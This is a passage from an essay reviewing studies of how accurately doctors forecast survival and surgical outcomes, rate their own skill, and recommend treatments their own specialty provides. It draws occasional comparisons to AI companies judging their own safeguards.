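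How doctors are asked for a forecast also matters. A large American study, SUPPORT, asked them for the probability that a patient would survive two months and six months, rather than for a date. A commentary published by CancerNetwork compared those probabilities with a statistical model's estimates and found no evident bias toward optimism or pessimism. White and colleagues found four studies that asked for probabilities. Doctors' forecasts in these studies tended to be somewhat more accurate, with C-statistics of 0.74 to 0.78 in the studies that reported one.

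Doctors can even look pessimistic if the question is vague enough. The "Surprise Question" asks whether the doctor would be surprised if the patient died within a year. *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 groups of patients, 68,829 people in total, and found that a "no" answer identified 69% of the patients who died. But an earlier review, cited in *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care*, found that only 37% of the patients identified this way had died. The doctors weren't necessarily mistaken about the rest, because someone can think a death unlikely and still not be surprised by it.

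### What doctors believe and what they would say

In *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, Lamont and Christakis (2001) also reported what the same Chicago doctors said they would tell cancer patients if the patient or family insisted on an estimate. The doctors had given the researchers their real estimates for 300 patients. They would have shared that estimate in 37% of cases, refused to give one in 23%, and given one they did not believe in 40%. Of the estimates they did not believe, 70% were more optimistic than their real ones.

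Doctors' median private estimate of survival was 75 days, the median estimate they would have given patients was 90 days, and median actual survival was 26 days. Most of the gap between the forecasts patients would have heard and their actual survival was therefore an honest mistake, and a smaller part was deliberate encouragement. Anybody who defers to a stated forecast takes on both errors. Most of the studies here record only private estimates, so they measure only the honest mistake.

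### Knowing the work and knowing the patient

The Chicago data also let Christakis and Lamont ask which doctors did best. Here they found that two kinds of closeness had opposite effects.

After the researchers adjusted for other differences between doctors and patients, doctors in the most experienced quarter had 63% lower odds of making an optimistic error than less experienced doctors, and 78% lower odds of making a pessimistic one. Without that adjustment, years in practice made no important difference.

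Forecasts were less accurate the longer a doctor had known the patient and the more recently the doctor had examined them. In UChicago Medicine's *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (2000), Christakis attributed this to doctors not wanting to believe that someone they know well will do badly. Smith agreed and described one of her own patients, a woman with advanced breast cancer, whose death Smith had been too hopeful to prepare for.

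If this explanation is right, attachment should produce optimistic errors, but the main text of Christakis and Lamont's paper reports the effect of longer acquaintance only for pessimistic ones. Each further year of acquaintance raised the odds of an overly pessimistic forecast, compared with a correct one, by 12%. Doctors who had examined the patient recently were also more likely to be too pessimistic. The study is therefore good evidence that closeness to a patient can make a forecast less accurate, but much weaker evidence that it makes the forecast more hopeful.

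A later study by Gwilliam, Keeley and colleagues, summarised by White and colleagues, found that accuracy did not depend on how long the clinician had known the patient or on the clinician's experience. Nurses who had assessed the patient within the past 24 hours were more accurate than nurses who had not, the reverse of the Chicago result for recent examinations. White and colleagues could not identify any group of experts who were consistently more accurate across the 17 studies that compared clinicians with one another, and seven of those studies found no difference.

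Three-quarters of the Chicago doctors called themselves optimists, but self-rated optimism had no clear relation to their forecasting errors. The oncologists with outpatients were no more accurate when they were confident in a forecast than when they were doubtful.

### Surgeons expect more deaths than occur

Surgeons usually overestimate how many of their patients will die after an operation. If doctors are inclined to think well of their own work, one would expect underestimates, because surgeons partly control the outcome.

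*Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) covers 34 studies with 33,657 patients. "Gestalt" here means a surgeon's unaided overall judgment. An earlier review, *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes* (Dilaver, Gwilym and colleagues, 2019), covers 27 studies, many of which are also in the 2025 review.

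Surgeons were good at ranking patients by their risk of dying around the time of the operation. The C-statistic ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 in the eight studies that reported it for these deaths. But in five of the six studies for which Yang and colleagues could calculate a calibration ratio, surgeons predicted more deaths than occurred.

| Patients | Deaths | Surgeons' calibration ratio | Risk score's calibration ratio |
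|---|---|---|---|
| 5,099 heart operations | 3% | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| 317 heart operations | 5% | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| 181 high-risk heart bypass operations | 6% | 1.97 | 1.23 |
| 537 leg amputations | 10% | 1.81 (consultants), 2.16 (trainees) | Several scores, one of them 0.55 |
| 150 written cases of emergency surgery | 17% | 2.19 | 0.98 |
| 30 written cases of chest surgery | 7% | about 0.7 | 1.72 |

The two studies at the bottom gave surgeons written summaries of past cases instead of patients to examine, and they produced the highest and lowest ratios. The only result that was not pessimistic is based on 30 such cases.

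Some of the pessimism in the bypass study came from its design. *Predicting mortality in high-risk coronary artery bypass* counted a patient as high-risk only if the surgeon had put the chance of death at 10% or more, so the sample excluded patients whom the surgeons had wrongly thought safe. Because every forecast was at least 10% and about 6% of the patients died, the calibration ratio could not have been below about 1.6.

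The other heart studies don't have this flaw, but in all three the risk score also overestimated deaths, by 22% to 30%. Concern for reputation and memories of bad operations can't explain a formula's error. Heart surgery may have become safer after researchers built the score, and a surgeon's sense of the danger may go out of date in the same way. Whatever caused the score's error could also account for part of the surgeons' error.

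The overestimate is not always large. Dilaver and colleagues list a study of 1,198 Spanish heart patients in which surgeons forecast that 10.8% would die and 10.5% did. In another study they list, of 163 patients, mostly emergencies, surgeons forecast 11% and 9.2% died. Anaesthetists' forecasts for the same 163 patients averaged 9.8%, slightly closer to the actual rate than the surgeons' forecasts.

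Doctors can also act on a forecast in ways that help prevent what it predicts. A surgeon who thinks a patient has a 10% chance of dying may book an intensive care bed and ask a senior colleague to assist. If those precautions cut the true risk to 5%, the forecast will look twice as high as it should have been, even though it was right for a patient given ordinary care. These studies can't distinguish this effect from misjudgment. They also leave out every patient the surgeon declined to operate on, so nobody knows whether the forecasts behind those refusals were accurate.

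### One forecast and three deadlines

In the largest of the heart studies, Renuka Jain and colleagues examined more than 5,000 consecutive operations performed at a veterans' hospital in Minneapolis between 1993 and 2010, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Eyeball test may not see risk accurately*. The surgeons' calibration ratio was 1.64 for deaths within 30 days, 0.76 for deaths within a year and 0.29 for deaths within five years. These ratios are easy to misread as showing that the surgeons were pessimistic about the operation and far too optimistic about the years that followed.

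But the surgeons had made only one forecast for each patient, with no date attached. The researchers divided the average forecast, 5.6%, by the share of patients who had died at each point. By five years 19% had died, which gave a ratio of 0.29. The risk score's ratio also fell, from 1.30 at one month to 0.23 at five years. Both ratios fell because deaths add up over time, so the fall isn't evidence that the surgeons were more optimistic about the long term.

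In *Long-term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation*, Gwilym, Pallmann and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians at 38 centres in several countries to forecast patients' risk of death before the operation. The clinicians estimated each patient's chance of dying within 30 days and, separately, within a year. The patients were losing a leg to poor circulation or diabetes, and 28% died within the year.

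Surgeons and anaesthetists together overestimated deaths at both 30 days and one year. They were less pessimistic at one year, with a calibration ratio of 1.20 compared with 1.91 at 30 days.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the short-term overestimates may arise because surgeons asked about 30 days instinctively take account of later deaths. That could well happen when the question doesn't specify a period, as in Minneapolis. It is a less plausible explanation for the amputation study, where clinicians could forecast later deaths separately and still predicted too many in the first month.

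### Leaks, walking and pain

Forecasts of complications in general were not consistently too high or too low. Yang and colleagues had calibration ratios for six studies. Two ratios were close to 1, two were about 0.7, and two were well above 1. The highest, 4.94, was based on forecasts from three surgeons. Surgeons were also worse at ranking patients by risk of complications than by risk of death, with C-statistics for complications mostly between 0.64 and 0.78. This may be because "complications" covers many different events, from an infected wound to a heart attack.

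Surgeons were clearly too optimistic about one specific complication. After removing a piece of bowel, a surgeon sews or staples the two ends together, and if the join leaks, the contents of the bowel escape into the abdomen. Dilaver and colleagues found two studies that asked surgeons, just after operating, how likely the join was to leak. In the Netherlands, Karliczek and colleagues collected forecasts for 191 patients. The surgeons expected 7.8% of the joins to leak, and 13.6% did. In Australia, Sammour and colleagues collected forecasts for 83 patients. The surgeons expected 5% to leak, and 9.6% did. The calibration ratios (expected leaks divided by actual leaks) are 0.57 and 0.52.

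The surgeons also could not tell which joins were likely to leak. In the Australian study their C-statistic was 0.4, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from chance, while an online calculator scored 0.84. But the percentages imply only 26 leaks in the Dutch study and 8 in the Australian one, so the surgeons' 0.4 could easily be due to chance. The underestimate is more convincing because it was about the same size in both studies.

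Dilaver and colleagues report that surgeons in several studies of spinal, orthopaedic and brain surgery also consistently overestimated how well patients would function, how much their pain would ease and how satisfied they would be. The C-statistics reported for long-term results ranged from 0.51 to 0.75. However, surgeons accurately predicted whether patients with a broken hip would be walking 90 days after emergency surgery.

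Surgeons overestimate deaths, underestimate leaks and expect better long-term results from their operations than patients get, so whether they are optimistic depends on which outcome they are predicting.

### Does seniority help?

Yang and colleagues found four studies that compared the C-statistics of consultants, who are fully trained specialists, with those of surgeons still in training. Consultants did better in three of them. In Marwaha and colleagues' study of complications, consultants scored 0.72 and trainees 0.56. In Woodfield and colleagues' study, the C-statistic fell with seniority, from 0.85 for junior trainees to 0.82 for senior trainees and 0.76 for consultants, although only 24 surgeons made nearly all of those forecasts.

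Dilaver and colleagues reviewed mostly different studies six years earlier and found the opposite. Trainees tended to do better in three of their four studies. The Woodfield study appears in both reviews, so together they cover seven studies, of which four favour the seniors and three the trainees.

Where seniority helps, it seems to improve how well doctors rank patients by risk more than how accurately they estimate the size of that risk. In the 30-day results of the amputation study, consultants ranked patients better than trainees did, with a higher C-statistic for deaths, complications and repeat operations. Their calibration was better than the trainees' for deaths (1.81 against 2.16) but worse for complications (1.69 against 1.47) and repeat operations (2.16 against 1.95). We would expect this pattern if seeing many patients teaches surgeons which ones are in more danger but not how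 much danger they are in.

Comparing specialties tests the effect of familiarity more directly. CTSNet's *Comparison of Internal Medicine and General Surgery Residents' Assessments of Risk* summarises a study in which residents, who are doctors in specialist training, estimated risks from seven descriptions of patients facing complex major surgery. Some were training as surgeons and others in internal medicine, which treats patients without operating. Most residents in both groups overestimated every type of risk, on average by a quarter to a third.

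The two groups made similar errors, but the surgical residents were more confident in their estimates and less likely to use published risk models. Surgical training had apparently made them more confident but no more accurate.

The researchers measured the residents' errors against a risk model's predictions, not against what happened to real patients, and risk models can be wrong too, as the heart studies show. Residents are also beginners in both specialties, so the study can't show whether the groups would diverge after twenty years of practice. Still, it compares doctors who operate with doctors who don't, which most of this research does not do. If both groups overestimate surgical risk by the same amount, operating is unlikely to be the cause.

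### Why the direction depends on the outcome

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the errors in surgeons' forecasts. Each also implies predictions about outcomes it was not meant to explain, which can be compared with the findings.

| | Deaths soon after surgery | Leaks from bowel joins | Long-term function and pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What surgeons forecast** | Too many | Too few | Too good a result |
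| Defensive caution predicts | Too many | Too many | Too poor a result |
| Memorable disasters predict | Too many | Too many | No clear direction |
| Missing follow-up predicts | Little error | Little error | Errors, direction unclear |
| Reluctance to foresee one's own technical failure predicts | Too few, if it has any effect | Too few | Too good a result |

No row matches the findings in all three columns, so at least two of these causes must be involved, or something not on the list. The tendency to overestimate small numbers, which explained a good deal in the surveys of treatment effects, could explain why the forecasts of deaths were too high. It can't explain why surgeons underestimated leaks, which were about as rare as deaths in these studies.

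Defensive caution is the idea that a gloomy forecast is safer for the doctor, because the doctor has given fair warning if the patient dies and everyone is pleased if the patient lives. Doctors surveyed by Christakis and Iwashyna (1998) said that patients might judge them harshly for a wrong prognosis. One study in Dilaver and colleagues' review found that surgeons expected too many complications in planned operations and too few in emergencies. This also fits defensive caution, since a surgeon has more reason to be wary when the patient could safely stay at home.

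But the doctors mostly gave these forecasts to researchers, who would not sue them. When the Chicago doctors imagined speaking to a patient, which is when caution ought to matter most, they would have given a figure more optimistic than their own estimate more than twice as often as a more pessimistic one. Caution may affect forecasts differently for a surgeon, who can be blamed for a death, than for a doctor whose patient is dying anyway, but that would not explain the leaks.

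Memory is a more promising explanation for why doctors overestimated deaths. Yang and colleagues suggest that a surgeon remembers the patient who died better than the many who went home. Gwilym and colleagues similarly explain why their clinicians overestimated deaths more at 30 days than at one year: a death on the ward is more distressing and easier to recall than one that happens months later elsewhere. But this explanation doesn't fit well with the comparison of residents, because doctors in internal medicine should have fewer such memories of surgery, yet they overestimated its risks just as much. It also doesn't fit well with surgeons expecting too few leaks, which are frightening and memorable too.

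Missing follow-up probably explains why long-term forecasts are inaccurate. Dilaver and colleagues point out that surgeons don't routinely see patients beyond a year. In the amputation study, Gwilym and colleagues note that surgeons may stop seeing a patient once the wound has healed, before anyone fits an artificial leg. Physiotherapists and specialist nurses, unlike the surgeons, often work with patients as they learn to walk again. As expected, they were better than consultant surgeons at predicting who would walk, but only a little (0.69 against 0.67 on a version of the C-statistic for outcomes with several categories).

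Missing follow-up can't explain the direction of the errors. The staff of newborn units in Victoria, who also seldom saw how their patients turned out, were far too pessimistic about disability, while spinal and orthopaedic surgeons were too optimistic about pain and function. Dilaver and colleagues suggest that surgeons who don't see the outcomes judge from their successes, which they remember better than their failures. This seems to conflict with the claim that surgeons remember deaths best. The two could both be true if deaths are harder to forget than disappointing knee operations, but nobody has shown this.

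The remaining explanation is that surgeons are reluctant to foresee a failure of their own work. It is the only one of the four that predicts both the underestimated leaks and the overestimated function. A surgeon can attribute a death after surgery to the patient's weak heart, but a leaking join is more personal because the surgeon made it an hour earlier and presumably believed it was sound. The forecasts by spine surgeons at the 2016 conference also fit this explanation, since one of only two outcomes they underestimated was the patient's return to the operating room.

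The amputation study is the main evidence against the idea that surgeons cannot bear to predict their own failures. Surgeons in the study overestimated the chance that a patient would need another operation on the same leg, by 56% at one year and by about a factor of two at 30 days. Another operation often means that the first amputation had failed to heal or had removed too little. But surgeons may feel less at fault for a failed amputation than for a leak, since the outcome depends so much on the blood supply to the leg.

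Some of the apparent optimism about leaks may come from how cases are selected rather than from pride. A surgeon who expects a join in the bowel to leak can choose not to make one, and bring the end of the bowel out through the skin instead. Dilaver and colleagues remark that hardly anyone makes a join expecting it to fail. Researchers can therefore study only the joins that a surgeon had already judged safe enough. Selecting cases with low forecasts tends to make the forecasts look too low, just as selecting bypass patients with high forecasts made those look too high.

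*Clinical experience of the attending doctor matters* (Cats, Magermans and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,336 patients at two Dutch hospitals, 127 of whom had a leak from the surgical join in the bowel. Each day, the doctor responsible for the ward scored each patient's probability of a leak from 0 to 100. This time both the junior doctors and the colorectal surgeons overestimated the probability, though the surgeons' estimates were closer to the true rate. The surgeons were also better at spotting the leaks, with a C-statistic of 0.95 against 0.87 for the junior doctors.

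So surgeons can imagine a leak when their job that morning is to look for one. But these doctors were diagnosing a patient in front of them, not forecasting, and missing a leak is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The daily probability of a leak was also only about 1.6% (127 leaks in 8,050 patient-days), and people tend to overestimate probabilities that small. And the doctor on the ward was often not the person who had made the join. A cleaner test would be to ask the operating surgeon and a colleague who had watched the operation to forecast, before either left the theatre, whether the join would leak. If pride is the cause of surgeons' optimism, the colleague should expect more leaks than the surgeon does.

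## Surgeons' and doctors' ratings of their own performance

Doctors' ratings of their own work may be better evidence about AI companies' risk reports than their predictions of disease are. A surgeon who rates their own operating is judging themselves. An AI company that assesses its own safeguards is doing much the same, since it built them and will look bad if they are weak. A surgeon who predicts a death is not admitting fault, because the forecast depends mostly on the patient.

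Self-ratings are harder to check than forecasts, because nothing that happens later shows whether an operation deserved a 7 or a 9 out of 10. Researchers have to compare the surgeon's rating with an outside measure, such as an exam score, an expert's rating, sensor data or complication records. When the two disagree, the outside measure may be wrong.

### Seventeen studies of self-assessment

*Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) screened 725 articles and found 17 studies that compared doctors' ratings of their own knowledge or skill with an outside measure. Three studies used two measures each, which made 20 comparisons. Thirteen showed little, no or an inverse relationship between self-ratings and the outside measure, and seven showed a positive one. The studies differed too much to pool their results.

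| Who rated themselves | What they rated | Outside measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Confidence in injecting a knee | Observed injection of a model knee | Correlation of −0.25 |
| 62 US internal medicine residents | Skill at appraising research | Appraisal of a paper that experts had reviewed | Correlation of 0.15 |
| 67 New Zealand GPs | Knowledge of common conditions | True–false tests | Correlations of about 0.2 |
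| 311 US family medicine residents | Expected exam score | Actual exam score | Correlations no higher than 0.3 |
| 41 US family practice residents | Handling of psychological problems | Ratings by teachers | Correlations of 0.29 to 0.50 |
| 178 US primary care and emergency doctors | Comfort with diagnosing smallpox | Written cases and photographs | More comfortable doctors did better |

Davis and colleagues did not draw a sharp line between agreement and disagreement. They counted the correlations of 0.29 to 0.50 as positive and those of up to 0.3 as little or no correlation. They also counted a study of 55 Canadian primary care doctors as positive, although the doctors who thought themselves most sensitive to hidden emotions were significantly less accurate at diagnosing depression and anxiety.

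Most of these results show only whether doctors who rate themselves higher perform better. They measure ranking, as discrimination does for forecasts, so they can't show whether doctors overrate themselves. One study compared doctors' level of confidence with their level of performance, and found that 30 newly qualified Australian doctors were more confident than their marks justified on all seven procedures tested. But the doctors rated their confidence on a four-point scale while examiners marked them against a checklist, and Davis and colleagues thought the researchers had not justified comparing the two.

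Self-ratings were least accurate among the least skilled and the most confident. Residents who scored in the lowest quarter on the family medicine exam predicted their scores poorly. Newly qualified British doctors judged themselves less accurately on the skills they performed badly. In the knee study, the more confident clinicians tended to do worse. This makes it hard for outsiders to decide whom to believe, because confidence is often all they can see.

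Self-ratings agreed better with the outside measure for broad judgments by trainees, whose supervisors could give them feedback over time, and in narrow specialties. For example, doctors who called themselves skilled at recognising child sexual abuse agreed, as a group, with an expert panel on all seven of its interpretations of test cases, while less skilled doctors agreed on five.

### Thirty specialists and sixty insertions

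A cochlear implant restores hearing through a thin electrode that a surgeon threads into the inner ear. A rough insertion can destroy any natural hearing the patient has left. For *Quantifying Soft‐Surgery in Cochlear Implantation*, Aebischer, Mantokoudis and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 specialist surgeons from 11 countries as each inserted two electrodes into artificial models of the bone around the ear. The surgeons had a median of 20 years' experience with the operation. Sensors measured force and pressure, a camera tracked the electrode, and the researchers combined six measures into one score for gentleness. After each insertion, the surgeon rated how gentle it had been from 1 to 10.

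The surgeons' self-ratings had no detectable relation to the scores (rank correlation rho = −0.08, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none). The insertions they rated highest often scored below average.

The surgeons also could not tell which of their own two insertions had gone better (rho of 0.07), even when they rated them at least three points apart on the ten-point scale. Comparing surgeons with themselves removes differences in how people use the scale, which might otherwise be to blame. One surgeon's 6 may be another's 8, and average ratings did differ between countries.

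Sixty insertions are too few to rule out a weak relationship. A rough 95% range for the first correlation is −0.33 to 0.18, which does rule out the strong agreement we would expect if specialists could tell how well they were doing.

Aebischer and colleagues attribute surgeons' inaccurate self-ratings to the limits of perception rather than to vanity. The peaks in force are often too faint for a hand to feel, and the electrode movements that cause surges of pressure are too small to notice during surgery. Surgeons who had done fewer than 50 insertions scored significantly worse than the rest, so people can apparently get better at a task without being able to tell how well they did on a given day.

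The researchers used one model of the ear and one type of electrode, and they did not test whether their score predicts patients' hearing. A surgeon's rating might reflect something real that the sensors did not measure. The score also ranks each insertion against the others in the sample, so it can't show whether these surgeons overrated themselves.

### Rating the same video as one's peers

In *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2020) studied 25 surgeons who each volunteered a video of a typical sleeve gastrectomy, a weight-loss operation that removes much of the stomach. The surgeons and their peers rated the same videos from 1 ("surgeon-in-training") to 5 ("master surgeon"). The researchers compared these ratings with complications within 30 days of 24,186 sleeve operations and 12,888 gastric bypasses, a more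 complex weight-loss operation.

The six surgeons who overrated themselves most gave themselves, on average, 1.58 times their peers' score. The six most modest gave themselves 0.94 times their peers' score, only slightly below it. Peers gave the overraters an average of 2.98 and the modest surgeons 3.79. Multiplying these figures suggests that the overraters gave themselves about 4.7, close to the level of a master, while the modest surgeons gave themselves about 3.6.

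Part of this contrast comes from how the ratio is calculated. Its denominator is the peer score, so a surgeon whom the peers happened to mark harshly will have both a low peer score and a high ratio. The complication records are a better test because they don't depend on anyone's rating. After sleeve operations, the kind in the videos, the two groups had similar complication rates. After gastric bypass, leaks were more common among patients of the surgeons who had overrated themselves (0.65% against 0.27%).

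That is a difference of about 4 patients in 1,000 between two groups of six surgeons, and it appeared only in the operation that nobody had rated. It could be chance, or the peers may have correctly identified less skilled surgeons, whose opinion of themselves did not affect their patients.

Peers' ratings are an imperfect standard too. In *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, peers' scores for surgical videos were not significantly related to overall complication rates, although top-rated surgeons' patients had fewer obstructions, haemorrhages and repeat operations. Top-rated surgeons were also faster than the lowest-rated (59 minutes against 82) and did about three times as many sleeve operations a year, so the peers may have been rewarding fluency as well as safety.

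### What surgeons believe about their own complications

Surgeons' estimates of their own complication rates can be checked against registry data. In *Comparing surgeon perception to publicly reported data using NSQIP* (2023), published in an orthopaedics journal, surgeons at a large American trauma centre estimated how often their own patients had complications, returned to hospital or needed another operation within 30 days. The researchers compared these estimates with the hospital's data in NSQIP, a national registry of surgical outcomes.

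They expected surgeons to underestimate all three rates. In fact, 87.5% underestimated their complications, but only 35.4% underestimated readmissions and 22.9% repeat operations. (The percentages fit a sample of 48 surgeons.)

A surgeon nearly always knows about a repeat operation, having probably performed it, but is less likely to hear about every readmission, and less likely still to hear that a family doctor treated an infected wound. The share of surgeons who guessed too low was smallest for repeat operations, larger for readmissions and largest for infected wounds, as we would expect if they were counting the problems they had seen. Reluctance to admit failure explains this pattern less well, because we would then expect more surgeons to underestimate repeat operations, the plainest sign that something went wrong.

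The surgeons did better when they compared themselves with their department's average. About 58% were right about complications, 76% about readmissions and 87% about repeat operations. The comparison may have been easier, because if most surgeons are close to the average, anybody who answers "about average" will usually be right.

Records for individual surgeons are also very noisy. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients a year, each with a 5% chance of a complication. In about one year in four, luck alone will make the recorded rate 2% or lower, or 8% or higher. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes an analysis by Quinn and colleagues of NSQIP data on 2,724 physicians, in which the median reliability of individual results was 0.1. This means that roughly a tenth of the variation between surgeons' recorded rates reflected real differences between them. At that reliability,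 even if surgeons knew their true rates perfectly, their estimates would have a correlation of only about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1) with their recorded rates.

Noise of this kind can make a surgeon's estimate miss the recorded rate, but it can't easily explain why seven surgeons in eight missed in the same direction, since bad luck should be no more common than good luck. A registry that counts minor problems that surgeons don't consider complications could produce that pattern, and so could wishful thinking.

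Some surgeons don't look at the records available to them. In *Awareness of performance on outcomes after total hip and knee arthroplasty*, Van Schie, Van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues (2020) invited 445 Dutch surgeons to say how their group's rate of repeat operations compared with the national average, which they could look up online. Only 44% started the survey, and 55% of those who answered the question said they knew where their group stood. Twenty respondents worked in groups with significantly high rates, and nine of them didn't know this because they had never checked.

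### Why weak performers seem to overrate themselves

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the idea that the least skilled people overrate themselves most. In one of Kruger and Dunning's original experiments, students in the bottom quarter on a reasoning test scored at about the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same knowledge to do a task well as to notice that they have done it badly. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* cites Davis and colleagues' review as evidence of the effect in medicine.

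Luck can produce the same pattern even when surgeons know their own ability. Imagine 100 equally skilled surgeons who each know they would average 70 on a test. On the day, half are unlucky and score 60, while the other half are lucky and score 80. All of them rate themselves at 70. Sorting them by score makes the low scorers appear to overrate themselves by 10 points and the high scorers appear to underrate themselves by 10.

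This is regression to the mean, which can distort any study that uses the same score to identify weak performers and to measure their errors. That includes the family medicine exam in Davis and colleagues' review and the self-to-peer ratios of the weight-loss surgeons. It doesn't explain the low estimates of complications. It also doesn't explain the cochlear implant result, because Aebischer and colleagues did not sort surgeons by score to measure their errors.

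Researchers can control for luck by measuring skill twice. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, gave 151 students and graduates 48 puzzles to measure their skill, and another 90 to measure the errors in their self-estimates. Weaker performers still overrated themselves more, so luck did not fully explain this. But they were less confident than strong performers, and once the researchers allowed for how little information weaker performers had about their answers, they judged those answers no less efficiently than strong performers did. This fits a simpler account, in which most people guess a similar, slightly flattering figure, which is furthest from the truth for those who did badly.

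The limits of a scale can have the same effect. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) had 665 students in Moscow predict their marks in a statistics exam. A model with random errors and limits near 0 and 100 reproduced the Dunning–Kruger pattern almost exactly, because students with very low marks, like the GPs asked about small treatment benefits, had little room to guess too low.

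Psychologists still disagree about whether statistical effects alone explain why weak performers overrate themselves. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated two of the original experiments with about 4,000 people and concluded that low performers are less sensitive to evidence of how well they are doing. The medical studies can't settle this. Whatever the cause, an outsider who takes weak performers at their word will tend to overrate them.

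### Volunteers, trainees and a case of good agreement

Many of the participants in these studies were volunteers, who may not be typical. In one study that Davis and colleagues reviewed, surgeons who had agreed to rate themselves got higher marks for teaching from residents than surgeons who had not. Studies of self-rating may therefore miss the people whose self-ratings would be most worrying. If the volunteers are all fairly good, they also differ less from one another, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

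Sometimes self-ratings agree well with an expert's. In *Self-assessment in laparoscopic surgical skills training* (Ganni, Chmarra and colleagues, 2016), 35 surgical residents removed a gallbladder from a pig's liver in a training box. Each resident and an expert surgeon then independently rated the performance on the same detailed form. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.64, and the residents' average (33.4) was barely above the experts' (32.3). The experts had taught the residents beforehand and stepped in during the procedure when they thought it necessary, so the residents had some clues about how they were doing. Residents and experts agreed least about tissue handling and the use of the weaker hand (0.30), which surgeons tend to watch less.

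Trainees can also be too hard on themselves. *Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians* (Pattni, Scaffidi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies with 240 participants, 90% of them doctors in training. In five studies, participants initially rated themselves inaccurately. Their ratings were too low in two of these, too high in one, and inconsistent in direction in the other two.

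### Are doctors better at forecasting than at rating themselves?

Surgeons' forecasts ranked patients well by their risk of death, while the cochlear implant surgeons' self-ratings did no better than chance. The two tasks were not equally hard, so these results don't show that doctors judge patients better than they judge themselves. Patients facing surgery range from fairly fit to gravely ill, which makes them easier to rank than insertions by invited specialists. Anyone would find those insertions difficult to rank without sensors. A fair comparison would need the same surgeons to forecast their patients' outcomes and rate their own operating, with equally reliable measures for both, and none of these studies made such a comparison.

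The studies show that a self-rating can be nearly worthless as a guide to which performance was better, even when it comes from an experienced specialist with no obvious reason to lie. It is less clear whether people tend to overrate themselves. The weight-loss surgeons and the low estimates of complications suggest that they do, as do the underestimated bowel leaks and the overconfident surgical residents in the forecasting studies, but trainees erred in both directions. The studies also don't show that people who rate themselves inaccurately forecast inaccurately. An AI company's staff might predict a new model's abilities well and still misjudge their own safeguards, particularly against failures that leave no trace they can see, so an outside reviewer would have to test their forecasts and their judgments of safeguards separately.

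## How specialty and region shape what doctors recommend

Doctors who recommend a treatment they also provide are indirectly rating their own work. To see whether this affects their advice, researchers can describe the same patient to doctors from two specialties and compare their recommendations. They can also compare how often doctors in neighbouring areas use a treatment on similar populations.

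### Two specialties and one cancer

Localised prostate cancer, which has not spread beyond the gland, suits this kind of comparison because different specialists provide the two main treatments. Urologists remove the prostate, and radiation oncologists irradiate it. Doctors can also monitor the tumour without treating it, since most prostate cancers never kill or seriously harm the patient.

*Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists for treatment* (Fowler et al., 2000) reports a postal survey of a random sample of American specialists. In 1998, 504 urologists (64% of those invited) and 559 radiation oncologists (76%) replied. The questions covered men with tumours of different grades (how abnormal the cells look) and different levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer.

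For men with an intermediate-grade prostate tumour who were expected to live more than ten years, 93% of urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of radiation oncologists considered surgery and radiotherapy equivalent. But for most combinations of grade and PSA level, both groups were significantly more likely to recommend the treatment their own specialty provides than the other one.

According to Relias Media's *Comparing Recommendations by Urologists and Radiation Oncologists for Treatment*, urologists began to recommend radiation more often than surgery as grades and PSA levels rose. Urologists and radiation oncologists also reported giving patients similar estimates of the risk of complications, so they don't seem to have favoured their own treatment by playing down its harms.

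Specialists seem to have believed their own advice. In a 1988 survey described by Relias Media, 79% of urologists said they would choose surgery if they had the disease themselves, and 92% of radiation oncologists said they would choose radiotherapy.

### What fifteen years of follow-up showed

If urologists think surgery is better and radiation oncologists think the two treatments are equal, at least one group is wrong. Showing which takes outcome data, and there was little in 2000. AHRQ's *Urologists and Radiation Oncologists Agree on Some Aspects of Prostate Cancer Treatment* (2000), a press release from the federal agency that sponsored the survey, noted that randomised trials had not proved either treatment effective or ineffective.

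The British ProtecT trial has since supplied much of the missing evidence. Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 had a PSA test, and doctors diagnosed localised cancer in 2,664 of them. Of these, 1,643 agreed to be randomly assigned to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after a median of 15 years.

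| | Active monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men assigned | 545 | 553 | 545 |
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Died of any cause | 124 (22.8%) | 117 (21.2%) | 115 (21.1%) |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Had surgery, radiotherapy or similar treatment by the end | 61.1% | 90.4% | 92.5% |

The differences in deaths from prostate cancer could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.53). On survival, the radiation oncologists who had called the two treatments equivalent were therefore closer to the evidence than the urologists who preferred surgery. But only 28 men in the two treated groups died of prostate cancer, too few to rule out a modest advantage for either treatment. Urologists could also have preferred surgery for reasons other than survival.

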